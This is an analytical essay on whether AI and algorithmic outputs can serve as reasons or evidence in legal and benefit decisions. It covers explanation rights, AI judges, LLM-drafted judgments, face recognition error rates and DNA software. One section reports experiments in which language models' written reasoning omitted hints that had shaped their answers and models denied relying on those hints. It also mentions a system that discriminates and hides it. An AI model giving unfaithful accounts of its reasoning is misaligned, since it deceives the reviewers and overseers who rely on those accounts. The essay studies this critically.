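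American law supports this view for courts but much less for government agencies. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court said that an appeal court upholds a correct judgment even if the lower court relied on the wrong ground. But where the law entrusts a choice to an agency, judges may uphold it only on the grounds the agency relied on, or they would be making the choice themselves. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court went further and rejected the government's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that officials had contrived that reason.

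A good reason found later isn't always enough to support an official's decision. The unopened payslip may show that Pettit owes the money, and the office could cite it in a new decision, but the payslip is not evidence that the official who pressed the button had exercised any judgement.

### Why a score is not yet a reason

In *Newby v. Adelphi University*, a New York court reviewed a disciplinary finding based on a bare score. The university had found that a first-year student, Orion Newby, used AI to write a history essay, relying on a program that estimates whether a text is machine-written. The judge held that the finding had no valid basis and ordered the university to clear Newby's record. Adelphi is a private university, but New York judges can review whether its disciplinary findings are rational.

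A detector's score measures how closely an essay resembles texts the developers knew to be machine-written. A teacher who accuses a student could instead point to a cited source that does not exist, or to a paragraph the student cannot explain. The student can respond to either, for example by producing the source. An honest student can do little in response to a percentage except insist on having written the essay. As with Pettit's flag, the score could support the accusation only together with the detector's error rate, and Newby would have to be able to dispute that rate.

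In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated credit score. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment rated the customer a poor credit risk. European data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, but it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the scoring company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority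 or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's.

An explanation of this kind lets the customer spot a wrong income figure or somebody else's debt, but it does not establish that the score is a good basis for refusing the contract. Pettit might learn that five payments instead of six would not have triggered the flag, and still not know why the office thinks any of them were wages.

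The usual software for explaining complex models also produces explanations that lack the generality Schauer expects of a reason. Babic and colleagues describe one such method, LIME. For a rejected loan applicant named Steve, it builds a simple model that gives the same result as the complex one, and the lender can then tell Steve how much his income and debts counted in the simple model. Another applicant, Stacey, would get different weights, because each simple model matches the complex one only near the applicant it was built for. Giving Steve his weights therefore does not commit the lender to anything about Stacey.

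A related method, SHAP, divides a result among the facts that went into it. Babic and colleagues illustrate it with a shared taxi ride. If Alice books first, the ride costs $10, and Bob adds $10 when he joins. If Bob books first, it costs $15, and Alice adds $5. Averaging the two orders gives Alice a share of (10 + 5) / 2 = $7.50 and Bob a share of (10 + 15) / 2 = $12.50. Applied to Pettit's flag, SHAP might show that the regularity of the payments raised her score more than their size did. That could help an engineer improve the system, but it does not bear on whether the money was a loan.

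### Whether a perfect prediction could be a judgment

Better explanations would not satisfy everyone. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that an AI judge would be unacceptable even if it always reached the same result as a good human judge. In the article's thought experiment, a Martian can predict every judgment, word for word, from the positions of all the particles in the universe, and a "syntax monster" can do so from patterns in earlier texts. Each becomes a judge and orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings. When Tom asks why, the Martian can only describe an arrangement of particles that would have led a human court to print such an order. Tom is asking why he ought to pay, and an account of particles or word patterns doesn't address that question.

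An economist could use the same method without objection, because a market forecast needs no such rationale. Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that a legal judgment does need one, and that AI cannot supply it because it works from correlations. The requirement is deliberately easy to meet. Even a human judge who mechanically applies a pointless rule meets it, because a rule is at least the right kind of answer to Tom's question.

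Eugene Volokh, an American law professor, thinks it would be enough for an AI judge to write a persuasive opinion, whatever process produced the result. Ebrahimi Afrouzi replies that in many cases several results are defensible and none is the right one before the court decides, so the result's authority comes partly from how the court reached it. If a court picks one of the defensible results because of a word pattern and adds the arguments afterwards, the losing party has less reason to accept it. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it applies most clearly to choices such as the length of a prison sentence.

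The claim about correlations is harder to defend. A program that multiplies Pettit's £2,400 by 0.55 is applying the benefit rule, and it can cite that rule. Ebrahimi Afrouzi limits the argument to systems that learn from data, so it doesn't cover this program. But developers train some of those systems not only to imitate human writing but also by rewarding answers that pass a test, such as computer code that runs correctly. If such training still produces nothing but correlations, then by the same standard human reasoning is nothing but the activity of brain cells. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that conscious reasoning cannot be reduced to brain activity, whereas an algorithm can be reduced to the activity of its circuits. Philosophers dispute this, and it is a lot to assume in an argument against AI judges.

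Ebrahimi Afrouzi admits that juries are another difficulty, because they decide grave cases without stating a rationale. One possible answer is that jurors only settle facts, and factual findings do not need the kind of rationale that legal rulings do. But whether Pettit's money was wages is also a question of fact, so this answer would remove the objection to letting a machine settle it. The difference between a jury and a flag would then be that a defendant hears all the evidence the jury hears and can dispute it before the verdict, while Pettit may not know what the system compared.

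The argument is also weaker when a person decides. Ebrahimi Afrouzi accepts that a fresh human review might make up for the missing rationale, but thinks such a review would make the AI redundant and fears that tired or overworked judges would approve whatever they were given. The fear is reasonable, but the review would not necessarily make the AI redundant, because checking a proposed answer can take much less work than finding one.

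### The charge of a double standard

Other philosophers and legal scholars think critics of AI overestimate human decision-makers. In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) imagine an algorithm that recommends sentences for repeat offenders. Its designers know that it searches for patterns in past cases, but not which pattern produced a particular recommendation. Brożek and colleagues argue that we know even less about how a human judge decides, because research in psychology suggests that most decisions form unconsciously and that people supply the arguments afterwards. On this view, the opacity of AI is no special problem.

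Brożek and colleagues also dismiss the worry that an algorithm's decisions lack justification. The worry arises only if a decision's justification depends on how someone reached it, and they reject that premise because they distinguish discovering a decision from justifying it. They propose a system with two parts. The "intuitive" part learns from past cases and suggests a decision. The "rational" part works backwards from that decision, looking for legal rules and facts that would support it. If it can't find them, the system rejects the decision and tries another.

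This veto is the best feature of the proposal because it lets the written reasons change the outcome. Some judges likewise say they abandon a ruling when they cannot write a convincing opinion for it. But a veto only helps if the search for a justification can fail. Equal monthly payments are typical of both wages and shared rent, so a capable program could justify either a demand or a decision to close Pettit's file. It would be safer to make the program argue for the opposite decision as well, and to send the case to a person whenever both arguments look sound.

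In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) ask what kind of explanation people should get, without opposing a right to one. If Mary stays home on a Saturday night because she is saving for a house, that reason is a complete answer, and nobody asks for a record of her brain activity. Judges and officials also explain themselves by citing beliefs and aims. Yet in 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords opposed using AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless it could generate a "full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions, even if that meant losing some accuracy. Zerilli and colleagues object that this rule holds machines to a standard that no judge meets, and may keep better tools out of the fields that would gain most.

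Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, does not dispute that AI can be as transparent as people are, but denies that this settles the matter. The hidden processes in human minds evolved slowly and are similar from person to person, whereas those in AI systems change quickly and differ from system to system, so they may go wrong in unexpected ways. Some of Hill's examples are extreme, such as an AI that destroys humanity while following an instruction. A more ordinary one is a system that finds new ways to discriminate and to hide it. Hill would judge both people and machines by how stable, uniform and safe their hidden processes are, and so denies applying a double standard.

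Hill's argument suits the law because courts have built many of their procedures around familiar human failings. Judges step aside when they have a financial interest, and lawyers cross-examine witnesses who may be lying. Neither practice would catch a program that every benefits office in the country uses and that confuses people who share a name. But Hill makes human judgement sound more uniform than it is. Two judges can give very different sentences for similar crimes, while a program at least treats identical inputs alike.

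Zerilli and colleagues are probably right about what belongs in a letter to a claimant. Their everyday explanations are less useful when the system itself is faulty. If a program attributes accounts to claimants by surname alone, somebody has to examine its design to find that out. Even if the human standard is the right one, a flag alone does not meet it. Mary can explain that she is saving for a house, but the flag on Pettit's file comes with no such reason.

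### When the machine writes the reasons

A language model can give reasons, which the flag lacks. Given Pettit's file, it could write that six equal monthly payments indicate regular employment, cite the regulation on earnings and calculate the debt. Experiments show that the reasons a model gives are not always the ones that led it to its conclusion, though readers may assume they are.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, did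 so 39% of the time.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues asked models, without hints, whether one thing was larger, older or later than another, and then asked again with the two things swapped. Models sometimes answered yes both times, or no both times, and gave a coherent argument for each answer. The rate of such contradictions was 13% for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Asking a model about its reasoning does not necessarily produce a true account. In *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (2026), Walden found that models denied relying on hints they had demonstrably used.

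METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported a more encouraging result in 2025. When a hint was too complicated for a model to use without working through it in writing, the written reasoning nearly always showed that the model had used it. Many legal questions require such work, but a tendency to disbelieve claimants with foreign surnames does not, and it could affect a decision without leaving any trace in the text. Developers have since replaced the models in the 2025 experiments, and the percentages may not hold for current ones.

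The model's argument is still sound if the cited regulation exists, applies to Pettit and leads to the stated result, however the argument was produced. But the experiments show that a reviewer cannot treat the written reasons as a record of how the model reached its answer, and so cannot rule out a forbidden influence by reading them. They also show that a model can produce a fluent argument for a wrong answer, so fluency is no evidence that the answer is right.

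### Adopting an argument and signing a text

Courts faced a similar question long before language models, because judges sometimes copy from lawyers' submissions. In *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), a Canadian trial judge had taken 321 of a judgment's 368 paragraphs almost word for word from the winning side's submissions. The Supreme Court of Canada discouraged the practice but held that copying alone did not invalidate the judgment. The losing side had to show that a reasonable person would think the judge had not considered the issues independently. The judge had rejected some of the winning side's claims, which suggested independent thought.

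By this standard, a judge can justify a decision by adopting a sound argument that a language model drafted. The judge has to confirm that the cited cases exist and support the points they are cited for, compare the stated facts with the evidence, and consider what the losing party argued. The argument then becomes the judge's own reason for the decision, which should also satisfy Ebrahimi Afrouzi. Unlike a judge who signed the draft because it read well and can only repeat it, this judge can explain which fact would have changed the result or respond to a case that the draft left out.

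Two American federal judges had to withdraw orders in July 2025 because their offices had issued them before the usual review. Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew an opinion in a securities case after a lawyer pointed out invented quotations and misreported rulings. Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order that had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes. The order named people who were not parties to the case and quoted words that the law did not contain. In letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025, the judges explained that an intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity, an AI search tool.

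Wingate's corrected order still blocked the law. The first order may therefore have reached the right result, but its reasons could not justify that result to the state's lawyers, who had never heard of the people it described. The errors were easy to catch because anyone could compare the quotations with the statute, but an omission would have been harder to notice.

A judge cannot adopt some parts of a judgment from a draft. If a model's draft includes a statement that a witness hesitated before answering, that statement is worthless unless the judge noticed the hesitation. The judge must also make any choice that the law leaves to judicial discretion. A draft can set out the arguments for a two-year or a three-year prison sentence, but the judge still has to weigh them.

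### The trooper's report

First-hand observation matters more in a police report, because the report's value depends on what the officer saw. A state trooper in Arizona stopped Anthony Quidera on 29 October 2026 on suspicion of driving drunk at about 100 miles per hour. According to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), the trooper reported a smell of alcohol, open containers in the car and "six out of six" signs of intoxication in roadside tests. The report ended with a notice that the officer had used a program called Truleo AI to help generate it. According to *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026), the notice also stated that the facts came solely from the officer's account.

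Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner in Maricopa County, released Quidera. He said he could not "meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written all or part of the factual allegations, and so could not determine probable cause "at this time". He did not dismiss the case and made clear that it could still go forward.

Fenzel had a good reason to hesitate. A sentence about the smell of alcohol is evidence only if somebody smelled it, whereas a legal argument is equally valid whoever wrote it. A program that has processed many drunk-driving reports could easily add a typical detail, and a tired trooper might not notice. But according to the notice given to the court, the observations were the trooper's own, and officers often sign reports that others have typed or edited. A lawyer for the state police also told ABC News that troopers must check each draft against body-camera footage and that a supervisor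 must review it. Releasing suspects whenever an officer admits to using AI would give officers a reason not to admit it.

Fenzel could not tell the trooper's words from the program's. One remedy would be to ask the trooper to testify about the stop. California adopted another in a law that took effect in January 2026. Police there must disclose when they have used AI to write a report, the officer must sign it to confirm the facts, and the department must keep the program's first draft. A court that has the first draft and the body-camera footage can check whether the trooper observed all six signs or the program added some of them.

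## How much an output is worth as evidence

Pettit's flag, Osorio's face match and Newby's detector score all lacked a figure for how often such outputs are wrong in similar cases. Once someone has measured that, a reviewer can use fairly simple arithmetic to work out how far an output should change their mind. An output can be very strong evidence and still leave the person it points to probably innocent.

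### The likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose phone records would place 80% of robbers, but only 0.8% of innocent people, near the shop that was robbed. A record that places a suspect there has a ratio of 80 / 0.8 = 100. A ratio of 1 gives no support either way, and a ratio below 1 counts against the claim.

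The ratio does not by itself give the probability that the suspect is guilty. That also depends on how probable guilt was beforehand, which often comes from a base rate, meaning how common the thing looked for is among the people examined. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 20% means odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Dividing the odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability. The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

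### A search of ten million photographs

In a hypothetical case, a camera records a robber's face and the police search a database with photographs of 10 million people. The software wrongly matches one in every million innocent people it compares with the image. There is a 50% chance that the robber is in the database, and if so, the software finds the robber 95% of the time.

The police should expect 10 innocent candidates and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 guilty ones. On average, a candidate therefore has a 0.475 / 10.475 chance of being the robber, or about 4.5%. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. Before the search, each person in the database had a 1 in 20 million chance of being the robber. The match has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.000001 = 950,000, which raises the odds to 0.0475.

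So even with a ratio of almost a million, each candidate has a more than 95% chance of being innocent. Someone who hears that false matches are "one in a million" may think the candidate has only a one in a million chance of being innocent. This mistake, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, confuses how often innocent people match with how often people who match are innocent. The search is still excellent as a lead, because it reduces 10 million people to about ten.

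The same match would mean something very different if detectives had already suspected a man for reasons unrelated to his appearance. If they had put his chance of guilt at only 1% and then compared only his photograph, a match would raise that chance to about 99.99%.

Matches from live facial recognition can also be right most of the time. These systems compare passers-by with a watchlist. According to POST, the British Parliament's science and technology office, 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true. The false positive rate was 0.0003%, but this rate depends on the length of the watchlist. Computer Weekly reported in 2023 that software used by two British forces produced one false match per 6,000 people when tested with a watchlist of 10,000 images. A true alert shows who somebody is, which may be all an officer needs to know about a person already wanted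 by the police. But in the robbery, the match is also the only evidence of who committed the crime.

### Counting the same likeness twice

Suppose the police run 1,000 searches like the one for the robber, each for a different crime, and then check every candidate in one of two ways.

| Check | Robbers who pass | Innocent candidates who pass | Chance that a candidate who passes is the robber |
|---|---|---|---|
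| No further check | 475 | 10,000 | 4.5% |
| An officer says the faces look alike | 451 | 9,000 | 4.8% |
| Phone records place the candidate near the shop | 380 | 80 | 83% |

The phone records help a great deal because they don't depend on the candidate's appearance. The officer's opinion, like a witness's choice of the software's candidate, adds almost nothing. Under the table's assumption that officers see a likeness in 95% of true candidates and 90% of false ones, the ratio is only 1.06.

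The court should ask how often officers would see the same likeness in innocent people whom the software has already picked out. Officers might see it in only 1% of strangers on the street, but a court that used that figure would be counting the likeness twice. The officer's opinion would then have a likelihood ratio of 95 and appear to raise the probability of guilt to about 82%. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* warns that a human check may not catch the software's mistakes, because the software is often more accurate than people and makes its mistakes on difficult images.

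### Error rates for cases like this one

The invented error rate is much worse than the best systems achieve with good photographs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested systems on searches of 1.6 million police mugshots, with another mugshot as the image to be identified. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the best system in its 2025 figures wrongly identified somebody in about one search in 300 and missed about one correct match in 2,000. That is roughly one false match per 500 million comparisons. If false matches increase in proportion to database size, the invented search would produce about 0.02 innocent candidates at that rate, and a candidate would be the robber about 96% of the time.

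A database of 10 million is also realistic. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company whose algorithm came first in several of NIST's latest tests, reports that the largest of those tests involved searching 12 million identities. If the photographs are clear, the error rate has been measured and the image certainly shows the culprit, a match alone can make guilt probable. This is a difficulty for the view that a match can never be more than a lead.

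Images of a robber are rarely as clear as a mugshot, however. The system that did best at mugshot searches missed about one correct match in 30 when it compared kiosk photographs with visa photographs, about 18 times as many as with mugshots. Surveillance images can be much worse than kiosk photographs, and nobody has a large collection of them with known identities on which to measure the errors. Police can lower the threshold, the minimum similarity score that counts as a match, so that the software misses fewer people in poor images, but they then get more innocent candidates.

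The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured this trade-off in the software that British police use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, ran thousands of searches comparing photographs of 401 volunteers with a database of about 180,000 images. The database included the volunteer in some searches but not in others.

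| Threshold | Found the volunteer when present | Returned somebody when the volunteer was absent | Approximate likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | Unknown |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 500 |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 37 |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 8 |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 3 |

The last column, calculated from the other two, shows how strongly a match supports the claim that the person in the image is in the database. At the top threshold, the ratio is unknown rather than infinite, because false matches could still occur even though 3,914 searches produced none. At 0.75, the software produced roughly one false match per 1.4 million comparisons, close to the invented rate.

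The laboratory's photographs were generally good, and its database was about a hundredth the size of the police database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the test, the police database holds about 19 million images and is searched around 25,000 times a month. Officers must treat the results as intelligence, not evidence, and look for corroboration. The Home Office has also bought a new algorithm, which it says can be used at settings that produce no significant demographic differences.

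Police have a reason to prefer a low threshold. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, forces complained that a more accurate version of the system produced fewer potential suspects. A longer list may well help a detective who intends to check every name, but each name is worth less as evidence.

An average can hide large differences between groups. At a threshold of 0.80, the software wrongly returned a match in 5.5% of searches for Black volunteers who were absent from the database, and in 0.04% of those for white volunteers. The corresponding likelihood ratios are about 18 and 2,500, so the same score was far weaker evidence when the image showed a Black person. The figure for white volunteers is very uncertain because it rests on few errors. Among Black women, the false positive rate was 9.9%.

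NIST's tests also show such differences, but their size is disputed. Among the ten best systems, false positives were on average about 23 times as common for people from West Africa as for people from Eastern Europe. Brendan Klare, chief scientist of a face recognition company, told the Federation that the difference between racial groups is only about 1.5-fold in practice. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that the disparities remain in NIST's more recent results.

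A court should therefore ask for the error rate in cases like the one before it. Lau and Biedermann, in *Assessing AI Output in Legal Decision-Making with Nearest Neighbors*, argue that a judge can't tell from overall performance figures how good a particular output is. They propose retrieving the past cases most similar to the present one. Pettit's office could look up 50 earlier flags for equal monthly payments from a private person and count how many turned out to be wages.

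This works only if somebody established the truth in those earlier cases. If officials had accepted the flags without checking, nearly all of them would appear correct in the records. Defining similar cases more narrowly makes the group more like Pettit's case but leaves fewer cases to count.

Image quality scores rate how suitable a photograph is for matching, but they are not a reliable guide. Singal (2026) reports in *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* that a poor score does not always predict a failed match. When nobody knows the error rate for images like the robber's, the party relying on the match has a gap in its proof, which it can fill with a test on similar images or with independent evidence, but not with the error rate for mugshots.

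### A score is not a probability

A similarity score of 0.90 does not mean a 90% chance that two photographs show the same person, let alone a 90% chance that the person is guilty. The scale is specific to each algorithm, and the score does not reflect how many photographs the software searched or what other evidence there is. Even a confidence percentage displayed next to a match may differ from the true probability.

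In a test by the ACLU, Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress with mugshots of other people. The ACLU used the default confidence threshold of 80%, and Amazon replied that its documentation recommended 99% for law enforcement. Both points are reasonable, but a police officer who took "80%" to mean an 80% chance that a match was correct would have been badly misled.

Low scores can be misleading too. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first on the list, but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false ones. Algorithms have improved greatly since then, so that percentage may be out of date. To turn a score into a likelihood ratio, researchers must measure how often true and false matches receive that score under similar conditions.

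### How software weighs a DNA mixture

Forensic DNA analysis has gone much further than facial recognition in attaching a likelihood ratio to each output. Laboratories examine around 20 places in the DNA where people commonly differ. At each place a person has two variants, one from each parent, which the equipment displays as peaks. A taller peak usually means more DNA.

For a DNA sample from one person, analysts mostly multiply the frequencies of the variants. In a mixture, several people's peaks overlap. If there is very little DNA, some variants may not appear (drop-out), and stray fragments may add others (drop-in). *First impressions matter*, a study of how examiners report fingerprint evidence, recounts that earlier statistical methods for mixtures could be biased if the analyst settled on one interpretation before estimating how rare it was.

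Programs such as TrueAllele and STRmix test many interpretations of a DNA mixture. STRmix repeatedly tries a combination of genetic variants for each contributor, calculates the peaks it would produce and compares them with the measured peaks, giving more weight to combinations that fit well. It then calculates how much more probable the measured peaks are if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unknown person did.

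Suppose the program gives a 90% probability that the unknown contributor has a certain pair of variants at one place, and 5% of the population has that pair. If the suspect has it too, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18. The same ratio at a second place raises the combined ratio to 18 × 18 = 324. If one of the suspect's variants is missing at a third place, the ratio there might be 0.1, which reduces the combined ratio to about 32. Over 20 places, the combined ratio can reach the billions or fall far below 1.

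The programs sometimes produce results that favour the suspect. *TrueAllele Casework on Virginia DNA Mixture Evidence* covers 111 comparisons from criminal cases, ten of which gave a ratio below 1. In one of these, an older manual method had given a figure of about a million to one for including the person in the mixture, while TrueAllele's ratio was about 1,700 to one against. A jury would have drawn opposite conclusions from the two figures, although they do not measure quite the same thing.

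### Testing the programs

Developers and laboratories validate these programs on mixtures made from the DNA of known people. True contributors should usually get high ratios and other people low ones. *A Review of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* lists studies that tested STRmix on large numbers of non-contributors. Such studies can reveal exaggerated ratios because, if the ratios are accurate, no more than one non-contributor in 1,000 should get a ratio of 1,000 or higher. A ratio of a trillion is much harder to check, since no laboratory can test a trillion people.

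According to *DNA Mixture Deconvolution*, a review of methods, 31 laboratories tested STRmix on 2,825 mixtures and obtained consistent results. The review also reports that STRmix and a rival program, EuroForMix, generally gave likelihood ratios within a factor of ten of each other. But *Examining performance and likelihood ratios for two likelihood ratio systems* includes two-person mixtures for which one program's ratio was more than 1,000 times the other's, and each program sometimes gave the higher ratio. A difference of that size hardly matters if the ratios are a trillion and a billion, but it could decide a case if they are 2,000 and 2.

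NIST also reviewed the research and found "not enough publicly available data" for outsiders to assess how reliable the methods are, according to ISHI News' *NIST Publishes Review of DNA Mixture Interpretation Methods*. The final version of the review, *DNA Mixture Interpretation* (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), also stresses that laboratories can now get a profile from a few skin cells, so a suspect's DNA may be in a sample for reasons unrelated to the crime. The ratio concerns only whose DNA is in the mixture, and a court needs other evidence to decide how it got there.

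### People v. Hillary

Two of these programs produced different results in a murder case in Potsdam, New York. Someone strangled 12-year-old Garrett Phillips in his home in October 2011. The police suspected Oral Nicholas Hillary, a former partner of the boy's mother who had briefly lived with them. The state police laboratory excluded Hillary from every DNA sample it could compare with his, except a mixture from under the boy's fingernails, where it could neither include nor exclude him.

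The laboratory turned to Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele. Cybergenetics (2016) estimated that about 95% of the DNA in the mixture was the victim's, and found no statistical connection between Hillary and the rest. The court described the result as inconclusive. After Hillary was indicted, the prosecution sent the data to John Buckleton, one of STRmix's developers. It wanted to use his analysis against Hillary at trial.

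In *People v. Hillary*, Catena (2016) excluded the STRmix result because the state police laboratory had never validated the program on its own samples, not because the programs disagreed. The judge accepted that scientists generally regarded STRmix as reliable. But laboratories differ in their equipment and procedures, so STRmix needs settings that fit each laboratory's data. Buckleton had to take some of these settings from other sources, and told the court that this was only the "next best practice".

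Buckleton had set the rate of drop-in to zero, so the program could not treat any peak as a stray fragment of DNA. According to the ruling, a higher rate would have helped Hillary. A program that performs well in validation studies can therefore still give a misleading ratio if its settings are wrong for a particular laboratory.

The judge also excluded a simpler statistic, because Buckleton himself thought it unfair to Hillary. It did not account for variants that Hillary had but the mixture lacked. The prosecution asked for reconsideration in September, but Catena refused, and he acquitted Hillary later that month after a trial without a jury.

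STRmix's *the People of the State of New York versus Oral Nicholas Hillary* begins its account of the ruling with the finding that the method was generally accepted. Cybergenetics' *Hillary acquitted of Potsdam murder by New York judge* (2016) claims that the case showed STRmix to be inadequate. The court did not decide which company's program was right. New York's highest court later upheld the use of Cybergenetics' program, TrueAllele, in *People v. Wakefield* (DiFiore, 2022), so general acceptance does not settle what a court should do when the two programs disagree. The court would have to compare their assumptions and how each performed on similar mixtures.

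### Whether courts can use such numbers

Many lawyers doubt that judges and jurors can handle this kind of reasoning, and the English Court of Appeal shared that doubt in *R v Adams* (1996). Denis Adams was accused of rape. The DNA evidence against him was strong, but the victim had not picked him out of an identity parade and his girlfriend gave him an alibi. A defence expert taught the jury to use Bayes' theorem to combine this evidence. The court ordered a retrial and said that jurors should weigh evidence with common sense, not a formula.

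The court found a better approach later that year in *R v Doheny and Adams*, which involved a different Adams. It suggested that a judge could tell jurors that perhaps four or five men in the country had the DNA profile found at the scene, and that the defendant was one of them. The jurors would then decide, on all the evidence, whether they were sure it was the defendant, which is Bayesian reasoning without the formula. An officer could similarly explain that the invented search would probably return about ten innocent people, and that the robber might not be among the candidates.

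In *Communicating Statistical DNA Evidence* (2003), Lindsey, Hertwig and Gigerenzer found that law students and legal professionals in Germany reasoned much better about DNA matches when they read the information as counts of people rather than probabilities. For a similar reason, Lau and Biedermann want measures that laypeople can understand. The similar past cases they propose would also suit judges, who are used to working with precedents.

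A more serious objection is that the numbers look more precise than they are. The 50% chance that the robber is in the database was a guess. If it were only 10%, a candidate would have a 0.9% chance of being the robber, rising to 49% with the phone records. If it were 90%, the figures would be 7.9% and 90%. A court should therefore distrust the exact figure of 83%, but it can be confident that the match alone is weak evidence, because that holds for any reasonable guess.

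Refusing to use numbers would still leave jurors to guess how often the software is wrong. A juror who hears only that "the software matched the defendant" may assume that it is never wrong. An expert can report the likelihood ratio and its uncertainty, and leave the rest of the evidence to the court. Lau and Biedermann likewise separate evaluating the evidence from deciding what to do about it, because a decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

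## Can a high probability alone prove a case against one person?

Suppose the office handling Ruth Pettit's claim has investigated 100 earlier flags like hers, for equal monthly payments from a private person, and found that 99 of those claimants had undeclared wages. To demand repayment, the office only has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, and 99% is far above that standard. But the figure doesn't distinguish Pettit from the one claimant who owed nothing. Lawyers and philosophers have debated since the 1970s whether such a number can be enough for a verdict, mostly using invented cases about buses and crowds.

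### Buses, gatecrashers and prisoners

The debate also includes a real case, *Smith v. Rapid Transit* (1945). In February 1941, an oncoming bus forced Betty Smith to swerve into a parked car in Winthrop, Massachusetts. She did not see the bus clearly, and there were no other witnesses. She sued Rapid Transit, the only company with a bus route on that street, although a private or chartered bus could also have been there. The state's highest court accepted that "perhaps the mathematical chances somewhat favour" her claim, but ruled against her because this was not enough. The philosopher Martin Smith, in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?*, finds this puzzling, because a civil claimant is supposed to need only a probability above one half.

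In Harvard's *Blue Bus*, a teaching problem based on a 1971 article by Laurence Tribe, a blue bus runs a driver off the road, and the driver can prove that one company operates four-fifths of the blue buses on the route. Most lawyers would not hold the company liable on that evidence, even though it makes the claim 80% likely. *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) points out that they would nonetheless accept an eyewitness who recognised the company's bus, even one who is right only about 70% of the time.

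In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom paid. The organisers sue one spectator for the price of a ticket, and the chance that this person did not pay is 50.1%. If that were enough to win, they could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid. In Enoch and colleagues' version, only ten of the 1,000 bought tickets, so the chance rises to 99%, but it still seems wrong to convict one of the crowd on that basis.

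In 1979, the American law professor Charles Nesson described a hypothetical criminal case. A distant witness sees 25 identically dressed prisoners in a yard with a guard. One prisoner hides in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. He then rejoins them, and nobody can tell who hid. Each prisoner is 96% likely to be a murderer, but a court that convicted all 25 on this evidence would certainly convict an innocent man.

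Martin Smith adapts these cases to reach the same figure as Pettit's office. During a riot, 100 people carry televisions out of a shop whose till recorded one sale. The police stop Joe, who is carrying one of the televisions. He has no receipt, but the shop did not issue any. He is 99% likely to be a thief, but Smith thinks we would wrong Joe by convicting him, or even by telling his employer that he stole the television.

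### What people do with an 80% chance

The psychologist Gary Wells tested these intuitions in 1992. His participants read about a colour-blind woman who was suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus had killed her dog. Some read that Blue Bus ran 80% of the traffic on the road and that the only other company there was Grey Bus. Others read that there were two companies, and that an attendant at a nearby weigh station, whose entries were correct 80% of the time, had logged a blue bus at about the right time. The two groups gave similar estimates of the probability that a Blue bus had killed the dog. But 67% of those given the attendant's evidence found the company liable, compared with 8% of those given its share of the traffic, according to English, Denison and Friedman (2022), in *Expectations of how machines use individuating information and base-rates*.

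Another version used evidence from the accident itself. An investigator compared tyre tracks on the dog with the tyres of all 20 buses in the county. The tracks matched eight of Blue's ten buses and two of Grey's ten. *평결 판단에서 웰스효과의 확인과 평결 오류 위험성 지각의 영향*, a Korean study of verdicts by Seok and Kim, reports that participants put the probability that a Blue bus was responsible at about 70% on average, but only about 20% of them found the company liable. This version resembles a database search, because the tracks narrow the possible buses to ten without showing which one was responsible.

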